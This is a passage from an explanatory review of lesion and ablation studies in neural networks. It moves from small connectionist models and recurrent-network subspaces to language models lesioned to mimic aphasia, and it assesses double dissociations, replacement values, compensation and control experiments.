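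Twenty networks, each with 16 hidden units, learned Bullinaria and Chater's task, in which most strings of digits follow a copying rule and a few are exceptions. Hidden units were then removed one at a time, and errors on the two kinds of item were compared. On average, 2.55 of the 16 removals in each network did no harm, 4.75 harmed both kinds of item about equally, 4.75 left the network better at rule items than at exceptions, and 3.9 did the reverse. Opposite deficits were therefore common, as one would expect in networks this small.

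They also worked out what each unit did before removing it, which most people who lesion networks don't do. They recorded each unit's activation for every item and looked for what the items that activated it had in common. In one network, ten units each encoded a single digit of the input. Removing any one of nine of these harmed rule items more than exceptions, by 25 to 43 percentage points, but removing the tenth left no difference between the two kinds of item. Three other units responded to the exceptions, and removing any of them harmed exceptions more, by 31 to 50 points. The remaining three had no interpretable role, and removing them made little or no difference. Apart from the tenth digit unit, the deficits generally matched what the units did.

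Medler and colleagues also looked for a simpler measure of specialisation. They reasoned that a specialised unit should be strongly active for some items and inactive for the rest, so its activation should vary a lot. In this network, the variance of a unit's activation accounted for 78% of the variation in how many errors its removal caused (R² = 0.78).

That is a strong relationship, but variance is a questionable measure of specialisation. If a unit is fully on for a share p of the items and off for the rest, its variance is p(1 − p). A unit that encodes one digit is on for about half the strings, so its variance is about 0.25. A unit that detects only the 16 of 256 strings that begin with 0000 has a variance of about 0.06, although it is much more specialised in the ordinary sense. The result may mainly show that a unit matters more if its activity changes from item to item.

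The relationship also depended on the type of unit. The hidden units in this network had a bell-shaped activation function, so they responded most to one particular total input and less to anything higher or lower. Medler and colleagues trained two more networks to judge logical arguments, one with bell-shaped units and one with the usual sigmoid units. The variance accounted for 81% of the differences in total errors in the bell-shaped network, but only 13% in the sigmoid network, which was not significant. The comparison is rough because each network had only nine hidden units, but it matters because nearly all the other models of brain damage use sigmoid units.

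The logic networks show more clearly how behaviour can mislead. The table gives the number of errors on each kind of argument after one unit is removed.

| Type of network | Unit removed | "If … then" errors | "Or" errors | "Not both" errors | What the unit had responded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped | H5 | 192 | 0 | 0 | "If … then" and "not both" |
| Bell-shaped | H6 | 0 | 0 | 192 | "Not both" |
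| Sigmoid | H2 | 150 | 167 | 0 | "If … then" and "or" |
| Sigmoid | H8 | 163 | 0 | 144 | "If … then" and "not both" |

The first two rows are a perfect double dissociation, but H5 responded to "not both" as well as to "if … then". The network could lose H5's contribution to "not both" without making an error, so a neuropsychologist would conclude from the lesions that H5 handles only "if … then". They would also conclude that H6 handles "not both", which is correct. A lesion shows what the rest of the network cannot do without a unit, which may be less than the unit normally does.

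Medler and colleagues conclude that a model must have some functional localisation to produce a double dissociation. Their experiments can't establish this, because they removed only single units from small networks. Ganis and Chater's spiral network produces a double dissociation even though every unit contributes to both tasks. It is safer to conclude that the opposite deficits in Medler and colleagues' networks came from specialised units, and that the deficits reflected only part of what some of those units did.

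### Separate wiring without separate jobs

Modularity can also refer to wiring. A network is structurally modular if its connections divide it into largely separate groups of units or pathways, and functionally modular if its parts make separable contributions to what it does. People often expect the two to go together. In *Are imaging and lesioning convergent methods for assessing functional specialisation?*, Thomas, Purser and colleagues used a network that allows some check on this, because it has two separate routes but neither was assigned a function.

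The network learned the past tenses of 508 artificial verbs modelled on English. Its 90 input units connect to its 100 output units by two routes, one direct and one through 20 hidden units. The direct route can learn a regular pattern by itself, but some irregular verbs require the hidden layer. The routes compete during training because once one has removed the error on a verb, no error is left to change the other's weights.

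Thomas and colleagues trained 12 copies of the network, cut half the connections in one route or the other, and repeated each lesion ten times. The table shows the average results for regular verbs and for the most irregular ones, such as *go*, which appeared three times as often in training.

| Damage | Regular verbs correct | Highly irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
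| Half of the direct route | 55.8% | 47.3% |
| Half of the indirect route | 76.5% | 29.0% |

Regular verbs depended more on the direct route and irregular verbs more on the indirect one, but damage to either route harmed performance on both, so separate wiring had produced only graded specialisation. The network did better on regular verbs than on irregular verbs after both lesions, so the results are not a double dissociation. Yet each damaged network did better than the other on one kind of verb, which two levels of damage to a single resource could not explain. Comparing the two damaged networks is therefore more informative here than comparing the two kinds of verb.

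Thomas and colleagues then did something that resembles a brain scan. For each unit in the intact network, they multiplied its activation by the total size of its weights, ignoring whether the weights were positive or negative:

activity of unit j = aⱼ × Σᵢ |wᵢⱼ|

A scanner likewise registers roughly how active a region is, but not whether its cells excite or inhibit others. The researchers averaged this measure over each route and compared kinds of verb. Highly irregular verbs now seemed to rely more on the direct route, the opposite of what the lesions had suggested.

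Irregular verbs produced more total activity in the direct route than regular verbs did. In the indirect route, they produced a different pattern with about the same total. For example, if two hidden units have activities of 0.9 and 0.1 for one verb and 0.1 and 0.9 for another, the patterns are very different but both add up to 1. When Thomas and colleagues compared patterns instead of totals, regular verbs were more similar to new verbs that rhymed with them than to irregular verbs. A method that measures only total activity would have missed the indirect route, which irregular verbs needed most.

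Lesions are not necessarily more accurate than scans, because units that lose their input still have an activation set by their biases. Thomas and colleagues cut every connection from the input, so the network gave the same output for every verb. That output was slightly closer to the irregular past tenses than to the regular ones, with an average error of 0.451 against 0.492. When they also cut the connections from the hidden units, the difference almost disappeared (0.484 against 0.498). So the hidden units had been pushing the output towards frequent irregular verbs even when they had no information about which verb to produce.

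Damage to the indirect route therefore removes this constant output as well as the route's response to its input. Losing the constant output could cause some of the deficit on irregular verbs, but probably only a small part, since the same output can't be correct for many different verbs. Thomas and colleagues did not measure how much of the 18-point gap between the two lesions this loss explains. They take the loss as a reason to doubt that a damaged system is just a normal one with a piece missing.

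### Modules that involve every unit

Specialised groups can also form without divisions in the wiring. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks to do many of the tasks that neuroscientists give to animals, such as comparing two stimuli or remembering one during a delay. In some networks, clusters of units became specialised for particular tasks, and lesioning a cluster affected some tasks more than others. Whether such clusters formed depended on the activation function.

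Clusters appeared with the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), which is close to 0 for negative inputs and rises without limit for positive ones. They did not appear with tanh, an S-shaped curve like the sigmoid but running from −1 to 1. One plausible reason is that a softplus unit can stay almost silent throughout a task, while a tanh unit is silent only if its input happens to stay near zero.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, repeated the comparison with 11 tasks and 256 units. They concentrated on two tasks that have little in common. In one, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the other, it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. They measured each unit's preference by how much its activity varied during each task:

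preference = (variance in task A − variance in task B) / (variance in task A + variance in task B)

A unit that varies only in task A scores 1, one that varies only in task B scores −1, and one that varies equally in both scores 0. With softplus, 74% of the units scored above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 30% with tanh. Yang and colleagues had concluded from this kind of result that tanh networks lack modular structure.

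Saha and colleagues argue that this conclusion runs together two claims, that single units are not specialised and that the network's computation is not modular. A network with two units shows the difference. Suppose task A depends on a quantity a and task B on a quantity b, and the units' activities are

h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b

If a is 3 and b is 1, the activities are 4 and 2. The rest of the network can recover a as half the sum of the two activities and b as half their difference. Removing the first unit leaves activities of 0 and 2, so the network recovers 1 for a and −1 for b and gets both tasks wrong. If a lesion instead left activities of 1 and −1, the network would recover 0 for a and still recover 1 for b. That lesion would destroy task A and spare task B, although both units contribute equally to both tasks.

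A lesion can remove a direction in the network's activity, and each direction may combine many units. A set of directions spans a subspace. Saha and colleagues look for a matrix Q that converts the activities h into new coordinates z = Qh, divided into one block for task A, one for task B and one for everything else. They allow three kinds of matrix, each more flexible than the one before.

| Level | What Q may do | What a module would be |
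|---|---|---|
| Unit | Put the units in a different order | A group of units |
| Orthogonal | Rotate the activity without stretching it | A set of directions at right angles to those of the other module |
| Linear | Also stretch and skew it, within a limit | A set of directions that may lie at other angles to those of the other module |

The example above needs only a rotation, because the directions for a and b are at right angles. If they were at 45 degrees, no rotation could align each with its own coordinate, but a general linear map could. Without the limit on stretching, a map could exaggerate tiny differences in activity.

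To test a division, Saha and colleagues convert the activity to the new coordinates at every time step, set one block to zero, convert back and let the network continue. They summarise the effects with a double dissociation index:

DDI = smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop (or 0 if this is negative)

The intended drops are the losses of accuracy on task A after removing A's block and on task B after removing B's. The unintended drops are the losses on the other task in each case. If the intact network is equally accurate on both tasks, any index above 0 means the two damaged networks show a crossover double dissociation.

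| How Saha and colleagues divided the network | Index with softplus | Index with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units, ranked by their preference | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Units, with a search for a better grouping | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, removing the units that seemed most specialised did so much unintended damage that no selective effect remained. A rotation brought the index to 0.37, and a linear map brought it to 0.47. The difference between these two results may not mean much, because in the softplus networks the linear map did slightly worse than the rotation, even though every rotation is a linear map. The search evidently doesn't always find the best division, so small differences between levels are hard to interpret.

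Two computations could involve every unit in a network and still occupy separate subspaces. The network would then be both distributed and functionally modular, and looking at units one by one could not reveal the modularity. Subspaces are an exact version of the case Coltheart described, in which two components are too thoroughly mixed for an injury to separate them. Removing units damages both subspaces. Damaging only one would require subtracting the right amount from each of 256 units at every moment, which a stroke cannot do. So the failure of ordinary lesions to produce a double dissociation is not evidence against modules of this kind.

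### Whether the fitting creates the separation

Saha and colleagues choose their lesions the way Shallice wanted to rule out, using a complicated rule designed to produce a selective effect. They adjust Q so that each block contains enough information to perform its own task. Every 100 steps, they score the current Q by its selective effects on accuracy, and they keep the version with the best score.

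The fitting does not change the network's own weights, so it can't add a specialisation that was not there. But it can search a vast number of possible lesions for a pair with lopsided effects, much as someone could pick the two most extreme of Juola and Plunkett's thousand random lesions. Saha and colleagues measured the final effects on 500 new trials of each task, which rules out luck with particular trials. This test does not show whether a search this flexible would find a double dissociation in any network and for any two tasks.

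It does not find one for every pair of tasks. Comparing two stimuli and comparing them after a delay require much of the same processing, and the best index for this pair across all settings was 0.05 with softplus and 0.00 with tanh. A third pair, in which one task adds a cue about which stimuli to attend to, gave similar results.

A stricter check used ten tanh networks trained on a different problem. The networks received evidence about the motion and colour of a stimulus, and a cue specified which to judge. A linear map separated the two judgements, but neither groups of units nor rotations did.

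| What Saha and colleagues removed | Motion judgements correct | Colour judgements correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended drop is 31.4 points and the larger unintended drop is 3.6, so the index is about 0.28. That is higher than it looks, because a network that guesses between the two possible answers still gets 50% right, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37.

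For each network, Saha and colleagues made 100 random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts as the fitted map but in random directions. These maps had an average index of 0.0009. Maps refitted after shuffling the correct answers had an average index of 0.01. No control map reached the index of the fitted map for its network, so it is very unlikely that flexibility alone produced the separation. Saha and colleagues ran these two controls only on the motion and colour networks, not on the networks behind the figures of 0.37 and 0.47.

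The controls also don't show what the separated subspaces do. Motion and colour enter the network through different inputs, so a lesion that erased only the evidence about motion would produce the same opposite deficits even if one shared mechanism made both decisions. Similarly, covering a person's eyes and plugging their ears impair different tasks, but this doesn't show that the person has two systems for making decisions. The last row of the table suggests that the two tasks share a good deal, since removing everything outside the two subspaces lowered both scores by about 15 points. Chater's warning about tasks that differ in only one small component also applies here, because subspaces of 15 dimensions each were enough to produce nearly the full effect, and together they take up 30 of the network's 256 dimensions.

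The fitted lesions are good evidence that the two judgements depend on different directions in the network's activity, but weaker evidence that the network contains two modules, if having separate modules means there is no large shared system.

### Finding information is not the same as impairing behaviour

Saha and colleagues also report separate subspaces in image and language models that others had trained. For images, they tried to separate content, such as the objects in a scene, from style, such as texture and colour. They combined 100 new scenes with 100 artistic styles and checked which images produced similar activity in each subspace.

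In an image model called Swin-Base, a linear map clearly separated style from content. An image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace did, and those in the content subspace shared its content five times as often as those in the style subspace. Both ratios were close to 1 when Saha and colleagues only regrouped the units, and also when they fitted a map to shuffled labels. The method failed, as it should, to separate an image's content from the category that content belongs to. It also separated content and style poorly in ResNets, an older family of image models.

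Researchers tried to separate grammar and meaning into two subspaces of a language model, then searched each subspace for sentences with the same structure or the same meaning. The score is 0 if searches in both subspaces find matching sentences equally often and 1 if only searches in the intended subspace find any. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, regrouping the units scored 0 for both grammar and meaning, while a linear map scored 0.95 for grammar and 0.79 for meaning.

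These tests show where information is, but nobody removed a subspace and measured what the model could no longer do, so they are not double dissociations in the sense used for patients or for the recurrent networks. Removal matters because a network may contain information along a direction it does not need. In Saha and colleagues' motion and colour networks, for example, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion well (R² = 0.77), yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

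They suggest the missing experiment, which is to remove the content subspace from an image model and test whether the model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures.

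## What ablation can show about the organisation of language models

Since 2025, several groups have removed parts of language models and measured how the models' answers changed. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The models studied are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each have two parts. In the attention part, several attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately through a layer of hidden units. A mixture-of-experts model splits the feed-forward part into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A model without experts is called dense.

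Most of these researchers compare their damaged models with people who have aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and leave out function words and endings, but understand relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but say little that makes sense, and understand poorly. If one lesion gave a model the symptoms of Broca's aphasia and another those of Wernicke's, the result would look much like the classic evidence for separate components.

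### Three conclusions of increasing strength

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | A network that supports it but not the stronger conclusion below |
|---|---|---|
| A component affects two tasks differently | A lesion scored on both tasks, with a larger gap than equally harmful lesions elsewhere produce | Thomas and colleagues' past-tense network, where damage to either route harmed all verbs, but to different degrees |
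| The two tasks can be disrupted independently | Two lesions that each do great harm to one task and almost none to the other | Saha and colleagues' motion and colour networks, where both judgements also needed a large shared remainder |
| Each task has its own module | Independent disruption, plus evidence that each component does little else and that the tasks share little outside the two components | |

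Even a crossover double dissociation doesn't show that the lesions disrupted two abilities independently. The two lesions in Plaut and Shallice's reading network had opposite effects on two types of word, but each also left the network unable to read about half the words of the type it still read better.

Being able to disrupt two tasks independently does not show that a model has separate modules. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, removed transistors one at a time from a simulated chip and found some whose loss stopped only one of three video games, though no transistor is dedicated to a game. A part that one task needs may also serve hundreds of tasks that nobody tested. To show that a part is dedicated to one task, a researcher would have to test the damaged model on many other tasks and find out what the part does in the intact model.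 Claiming that a part is a module in the loose sense requires less evidence.

### Attention damage and feed-forward damage

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models of about a billion weights each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each layer has four weight matrices for attention and three for the feed-forward part. The researchers took one matrix at a time and set 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its weights to zero, for a total of 2,528 lesions. They used 20 prompts, such as requests to describe a happy childhood memory or to repeat the word *catastrophe*. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each answer for 21 symptoms of aphasia.

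At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. To compare the mix of symptoms, Roll and colleagues took the difference d between the two rates for each symptom and combined them:

distance = √Σ d²

The distance was 3.73 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 5.66. It is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Increasing the severity of a lesion by one step changed the symptoms by about as much (3.68 points). Given the symptoms of one lesion in a model it had not seen before, a classifier correctly identified the damaged part about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

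Roll and colleagues say that feed-forward damage leads to vague, formulaic or off-topic answers, while attention damage disproportionately impairs fluency and phonology (in text, mostly malformed words). Their figures don't support the double dissociation this suggests. The eight symptoms they list with the largest differences were all more common after feed-forward damage, led by unclear meaning at 2.72 points. The squared differences for these eight add up to 13.4, out of 13.9 (3.73²) for all 21 symptoms, so none of the other 13 can be more than about 0.7 points more common after attention damage. False starts, which count as a fluency symptom, were about a point more common after feed-forward damage. The study shows different error profiles, which is evidence for the weakest of the three conclusions.

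Many of the symptoms also had nothing to do with the damage. On prompts that ask for several sentences, repetition, stock phrases and off-topic remarks had an average rate of 33.4% in the damaged models and 32.3% in the intact ones. Subtracting the intact models' rates did not change the main comparison much, but a patient's symptoms mean little without a healthy baseline.

Lesion depth is a better candidate for producing opposite deficits. Missing function words and endings were most common after damage to the earliest layers, while phonological symptoms peaked about 60% of the way through the model. However, Roll and colleagues rescaled each symptom's rate to run from its own lowest value to its highest, which hides the size of the effect, and phonological symptoms averaged only 0.2%.

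They also doubt that the damaged models resemble patients. Fifty of 306 texts from human speakers fitted the template for a classical type of aphasia, but none of 255 texts from models did.

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer match. The researchers damaged layers of a 13-billion-weight model that can name pictures. They then gave its mix of errors to a statistical model that predicts from a patient's errors which brain regions the stroke damaged. In 67% of the picture-naming conditions, the predicted damage resembled that of patients with similar errors more closely than expected by chance. Errors of meaning mapped onto one set of brain regions and errors of sound onto another. But the statistical model had learned this division from patients, so it would assign errors of meaning to the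 same regions whatever had caused them. The match concerns the kinds of error, and the researchers do not take it to mean that the language model and the brain have the same organisation.

### Lesions to experts

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model look like natural candidates for modules because they are physically separate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, compared one such model, OLMoE, with a dense model, OLMo. They trained copies of each on transcripts of people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. For each type of aphasia, they ranked the experts (or, in the dense model, groups of feed-forward units) by multiplying each weight by its error gradient and summing the absolute values of the products over training. They then replaced the weights of the top 0.5% to 2% with random numbers.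 The upper figure is about 20 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts.

The damaged models were tested on the text-based parts of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test. Targeted lesions lowered the score more than random lesions to the same number of units. In the dense model, the Broca and Wernicke lesions came to do about equal harm as the damage increased. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion lowered the score faster, and the gap widened at around 2% damage. Wang, Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's experts allow a more localised mapping between damage and symptoms.

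The Aphasia Quotient can't show distinct deficits because it combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into one number. Two lesions that lower it by different amounts may differ only in severity. A double dissociation needs at least two scores, and the test provides four, so a graph of speech and comprehension after each lesion would have been much more informative. The main behavioural evidence for distinct deficits is how the damaged models answered one question, "How are you today?"

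An earlier study of OLMoE, *Bridging Brains and Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), did use two tasks. The researchers damaged each of the 1,024 experts in turn and measured how well the model could recognise grammatical sentences and judge whether two sentences had similar meanings. Damaging any one of 1,020 experts lowered the grammar score, and damaging any one of 551 lowered the meaning score, so at least 547 experts affected both. Most of these effects were tiny. Four experts were among the 15 most important for both tasks, and the researchers left them out of the larger lesions that followed.

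Destroying the top 10% of experts for grammar reduced accuracy from 75.4% to 57.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Destroying the top 10% for meaning reduced the correlation with human judgements from 0.57 to 0.11. But Wang, Sun and colleagues plotted the effect of each lesion only on the task used to choose the experts. Without each lesion's effect on the other task, the results do not show even a single dissociation. Any selective effect would also have overstated how cleanly the model separates grammar from meaning, because the shared experts were left out.

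### Lesions found by search

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose loss makes a model sound like a particular kind of patient. The researchers first trained a classifier on transcripts from patients and healthy speakers, and on examples of machine failures such as endless loops. To find a Broca lesion, the search silences each head separately and ranks the heads by how Broca-like the classifier rates the resulting answer. It then silences heads cumulatively from the top of the list until the classifier gives Broca's aphasia a probability above 50%. Finally, it restores any heads it can without losing the effect.

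The researchers applied this to 11 models, asking each to tell the story of Cinderella and to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They found Broca lesions in 15 of the 22 cases and Wernicke lesions in 17. For example, silencing 101 of the 1,600 heads in a Llama 2 model turned a fluent Cinderella story into "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

They conclude that language functions belong to discrete but heavily entangled circuits. Broca and Wernicke lesions of the same model shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, about three times as many as expected by chance. Some of this overlap may come from the search method. In the same Llama model, silencing any one of about 1,300 heads had no effect on the Cinderella story. These heads tie in both rankings, and the search takes tied heads in the same order, starting from the first layer, so two large lesions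 will tend to share some heads even if those heads have no particular function.

The evidence for discrete circuits is weaker than the evidence for entanglement. When the researchers gave the damaged models new prompts, the intended type of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 answers. The lesions did harm language in general, reducing the median score on 15 short questions from 8.5 to 4. So a "Broca lesion" is one that produced a single Broca-like answer to a single prompt. This is not a double dissociation, because a deficit in an ability would persist across prompts.

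The same researchers had more success adding activity. They calculated the difference between a model's average activity when it read patients' transcripts and when it read those of healthy speakers, then added this direction while the model wrote answers to new prompts. With the Broca direction, at least one of two human experts judged 44 of 76 answers Broca-like, and at least one judged 9 Wernicke-like. With the Wernicke direction, the figures were 13 and 44 of 77. These opposite effects show that the model can produce two styles of disordered speech, but not that it uses separate parts to speak normally.

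Searching many components also makes it harder to show that any one of them is special. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, removed components one at a time and looked for any that affected comprehension and production differently. The first three measures of selectivity mostly reflected the overall damage to the model, with correlations between −0.88 and −0.97. A measure based on ranks fixed this. But with several hundred components to search, chance alone could produce a selectivity of 0.96 on a scale that ends at 1, so no component could stand out. Picking the extremes from Juola and Plunkett's thousand lesions raises the same problem.

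The two scores also had a term in common:

comprehension = log P(right word) − log P(wrong alternative)

production = log P(right word) − log P(model's favourite word)

If a lesion lowers the first term by 2 and changes nothing else, both scores fall by 2, so comprehension and production seem to depend on the same component. Changes in this term accounted for 96% of the variation in damage to production and 57% of the variation in damage to comprehension. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the claim that the two abilities fail together, and argues that no pair of scores taken from one next-word prediction can separate them. The problem wouldn't arise in this form for two tasks with different prompts and different correct answers.

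### What replaces the missing activity

To remove a component, a researcher must replace its activity with another value. Common choices are zero, the component's average activity over many inputs, and its activity on another input. A hypothetical component shows how much this choice can matter. On task A its activity is always 4, and the rest of the network has adapted to that constant. On task B its activity is 1 if the right answer is *yes* and −1 if it is *no*.

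| Replacement | Change in activity on task A | Change in activity on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 1 |
| Average over both tasks (2) | 2 | 1 or 3 |
| Average over the same task | 0 | 1 |
| Activity on another item of the same task | 0 | 0 or 2 |

When the replacement is zeros, the component seems to matter more for task A. With either of the last two replacements, it matters only for task B, which is the only task where it carries information about the answer. Thomas and colleagues had the same problem in their past-tense network, where a lesion removed a constant output along with the response to each verb.

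Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, worked out how far each replacement moves a real component. They asked models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in a single detail. Let a be a neuron's activity on one statement, a′ its activity on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing the activity with a value v gives a dose of

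λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

An intact neuron has a dose of 1. A dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron the activity it has for the opposite statement. Suppose the activity is 5 for the true statement and 3 for the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of 2 × (0 − 4) / 2 = −4. Besides removing the neuron's signal, this lesion pushes the activity towards "false", four times as far below the midpoint of 4 as the false statement does. With activities of 4.5 and 3.5, the dose would be −8.

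Replacing a component's activity with an average is safer but not always neutral. Ahmad and colleagues found that the average over the whole set gives a dose close to 0 overall, but not for every pair, especially if a and a′ are close together. If the researcher substitutes activity from another input, the dose depends on which input they pick. Two lesions that both "remove a component" can therefore differ in strength and even in direction, and neither difference can be seen from a single score.

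Roll and colleagues tested whether their results depended on using zeros as replacements, but they replaced weights rather than activity. In one Gemma model, they set the damaged weights to the average weight of the matrix. These replacement values were only 0.2% as large as the weights they removed, so the lesion was nearly the same as setting the weights to zero. When they used row or column averages, the difference between the text generated after attention damage and after feed-forward damage was much less similar to the original difference (cosines of 0.38 and 0.40, compared with 0.81 for the matrix average).

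### Compensation after ablation

When a researcher removes one component of a language model, others often seem to make up for it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, a 2025 study of attention heads, measures this compensation with an equation from earlier work by Rushing and Nanda. When a head is removed, the change in the model's preference for the right answer is roughly the compensation minus the head's direct effect. For example, if a head contributes 6 directly and the preference falls by only 4 when it is removed, the compensation is 2.

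Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensation is already present in the intact model, rather than coming from a back-up that switches on when the main component fails. In each of the four models, they found one or two neurons that mattered a great deal for telling true from false. Giving these neurons the activity they have for the opposite statement reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 53% to 57%. Other neurons, which they call counterweights, reduce that preference in proportion to the main neurons' signal. In the example, a counterweight would normally subtract 2. Removing the main component also removes the signal that the counterweight responds to, so the subtraction stops and the preference falls by 4 instead of 6.

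To test this, they varied the dose to the main neurons and measured the contribution of 81 later components. If a component is a back-up that switches on, its contribution should jump suddenly as the dose changes, whereas a counterweight's should follow a straight line. The contributions of 68 components changed reliably with the dose, and 52 of these components were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). Some other smooth curve might fit too, and the main experiments cover only one task. In GPT-2 Small, an older model, seven of ten attention heads followed the rule on a different task, and all seven were counterweights.

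Counterweights make it risky to infer a component's function from the effect of removing it. One counterweight in Gemma worked against the right answer in the intact model (−2.1) but supported it after strong damage to the main neurons (+3.9), so removing it would help the intact model but harm the damaged one.

Compensation can also create a false dissociation. Suppose a component contributes 6 to each of two tasks, and when it is removed, other components restore 4 on task A but nothing on task B. Performance then falls by 2 on task A and 6 on task B, so the component appears to specialise in B. Compensation can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that it grew steadily for one head as training on a task continued, until an abrupt change. Removing components together as well as separately helps reveal such effects. *Correcting Gradient-Based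 Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports compensation between attention scores, the numbers that set how much one token draws on another, in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

A lesioned network can also compensate by learning, if it is trained further. Wang, Sun and colleagues destroyed the experts most important for grammar, then trained only the intact ones. Training on ordinary dialogues raised accuracy from 57.4% to 65.4%, while training on the same kind of grammar test raised it to 98.9%, well above the original 75.4%. The intact experts could therefore learn to do the test without the destroyed ones, so a deficit right after a lesion does not show that only the lost components could do the task.

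### Controls from the older simulations

Random lesions are the most common control. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compares an intact model, a model with selected weights removed and a model with random weights removed. It also spreads the selected weights over all layers, so that damage to one critical layer can't explain the result. Comparison with random lesions shows that the choice of weights matters, but not that the lesion is selective for a task.

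Lesions of the same size may also differ in how much harm they do. In OLMoE, an expert that the model never uses during training receives no gradient, so a ranking based on gradients favours heavily used experts. Destroying 20 of these should hurt performance more than destroying 20 random experts, regardless of their function. A fairer control would use random experts that are used equally often, or random lesions that lower the overall score by the same amount. Plaut and Shallice's two lesions were roughly matched in how much they lowered the overall score.

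Repeating the random choice also matters. In a small check on one Gemma model, Roll and colleagues set a random 75% of a matrix to zero and repeated this with different random choices. The symptoms of two lesions to the same matrix differed by 13.5 points on average, compared with 17.3 points for a lesion to an attention matrix and one to a feed-forward matrix. Most of the average difference between lesions was therefore not due to which part they damaged.

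To check for resource artefacts, a researcher can damage each component at many severities and plot the score on task A against the score on task B. If the points for both components lie along one rising curve, different amounts of damage to a single resource would explain them. If one component's points lie clearly above that curve and the other's below it, a single resource is not enough to explain them. Testing at only one severity can also miss an effect. In models with 7 billion weights, Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms after damaging one layer, but damaging several layers at once brought back the difference between attention and feed-forward lesions.

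The items for the two tasks should be equally frequent in training and equally hard for the intact model. Otherwise a lesion may simply remove whatever was closest to failing, as it did in Bullinaria's networks. For a language model, one could choose items that the intact model gets right by the same margin. One could also check that the result holds with another set of items, since Guest and colleagues reversed a deficit by changing the items. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, used closely matched true and false statements that differed in only one detail, and kept only pairs that the intact model judged correctly.

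If a search chose the components, the test needs prompts that the search never used. The result of 1 in 184 shows how much testing on new prompts can change the conclusion. Ahmad and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing their 81 components from the weights alone, before they damaged anything. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ranked the experts using patients' transcripts and scored the damage with a separate clinical test.

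Repeating an ablation across several training runs is the hardest control to provide. A specialised head or expert may be an accident of one run, as Hinton and Shallice's advantage for food words was. The five models that Roll and colleagues used differ in design and training data, so they are not repeated runs of one model, but agreement among them is still useful. All five showed a difference in the same general direction. The p-value was 0.09 when each model counted as one observation and 0.33 when each of the three families did. With so few models, the test could hardly have given smaller values. Training a billion-weight model 20 times would be expensive, but researchers could train many small transformers on the same text and check whether the same lesions produce the same deficits in each.
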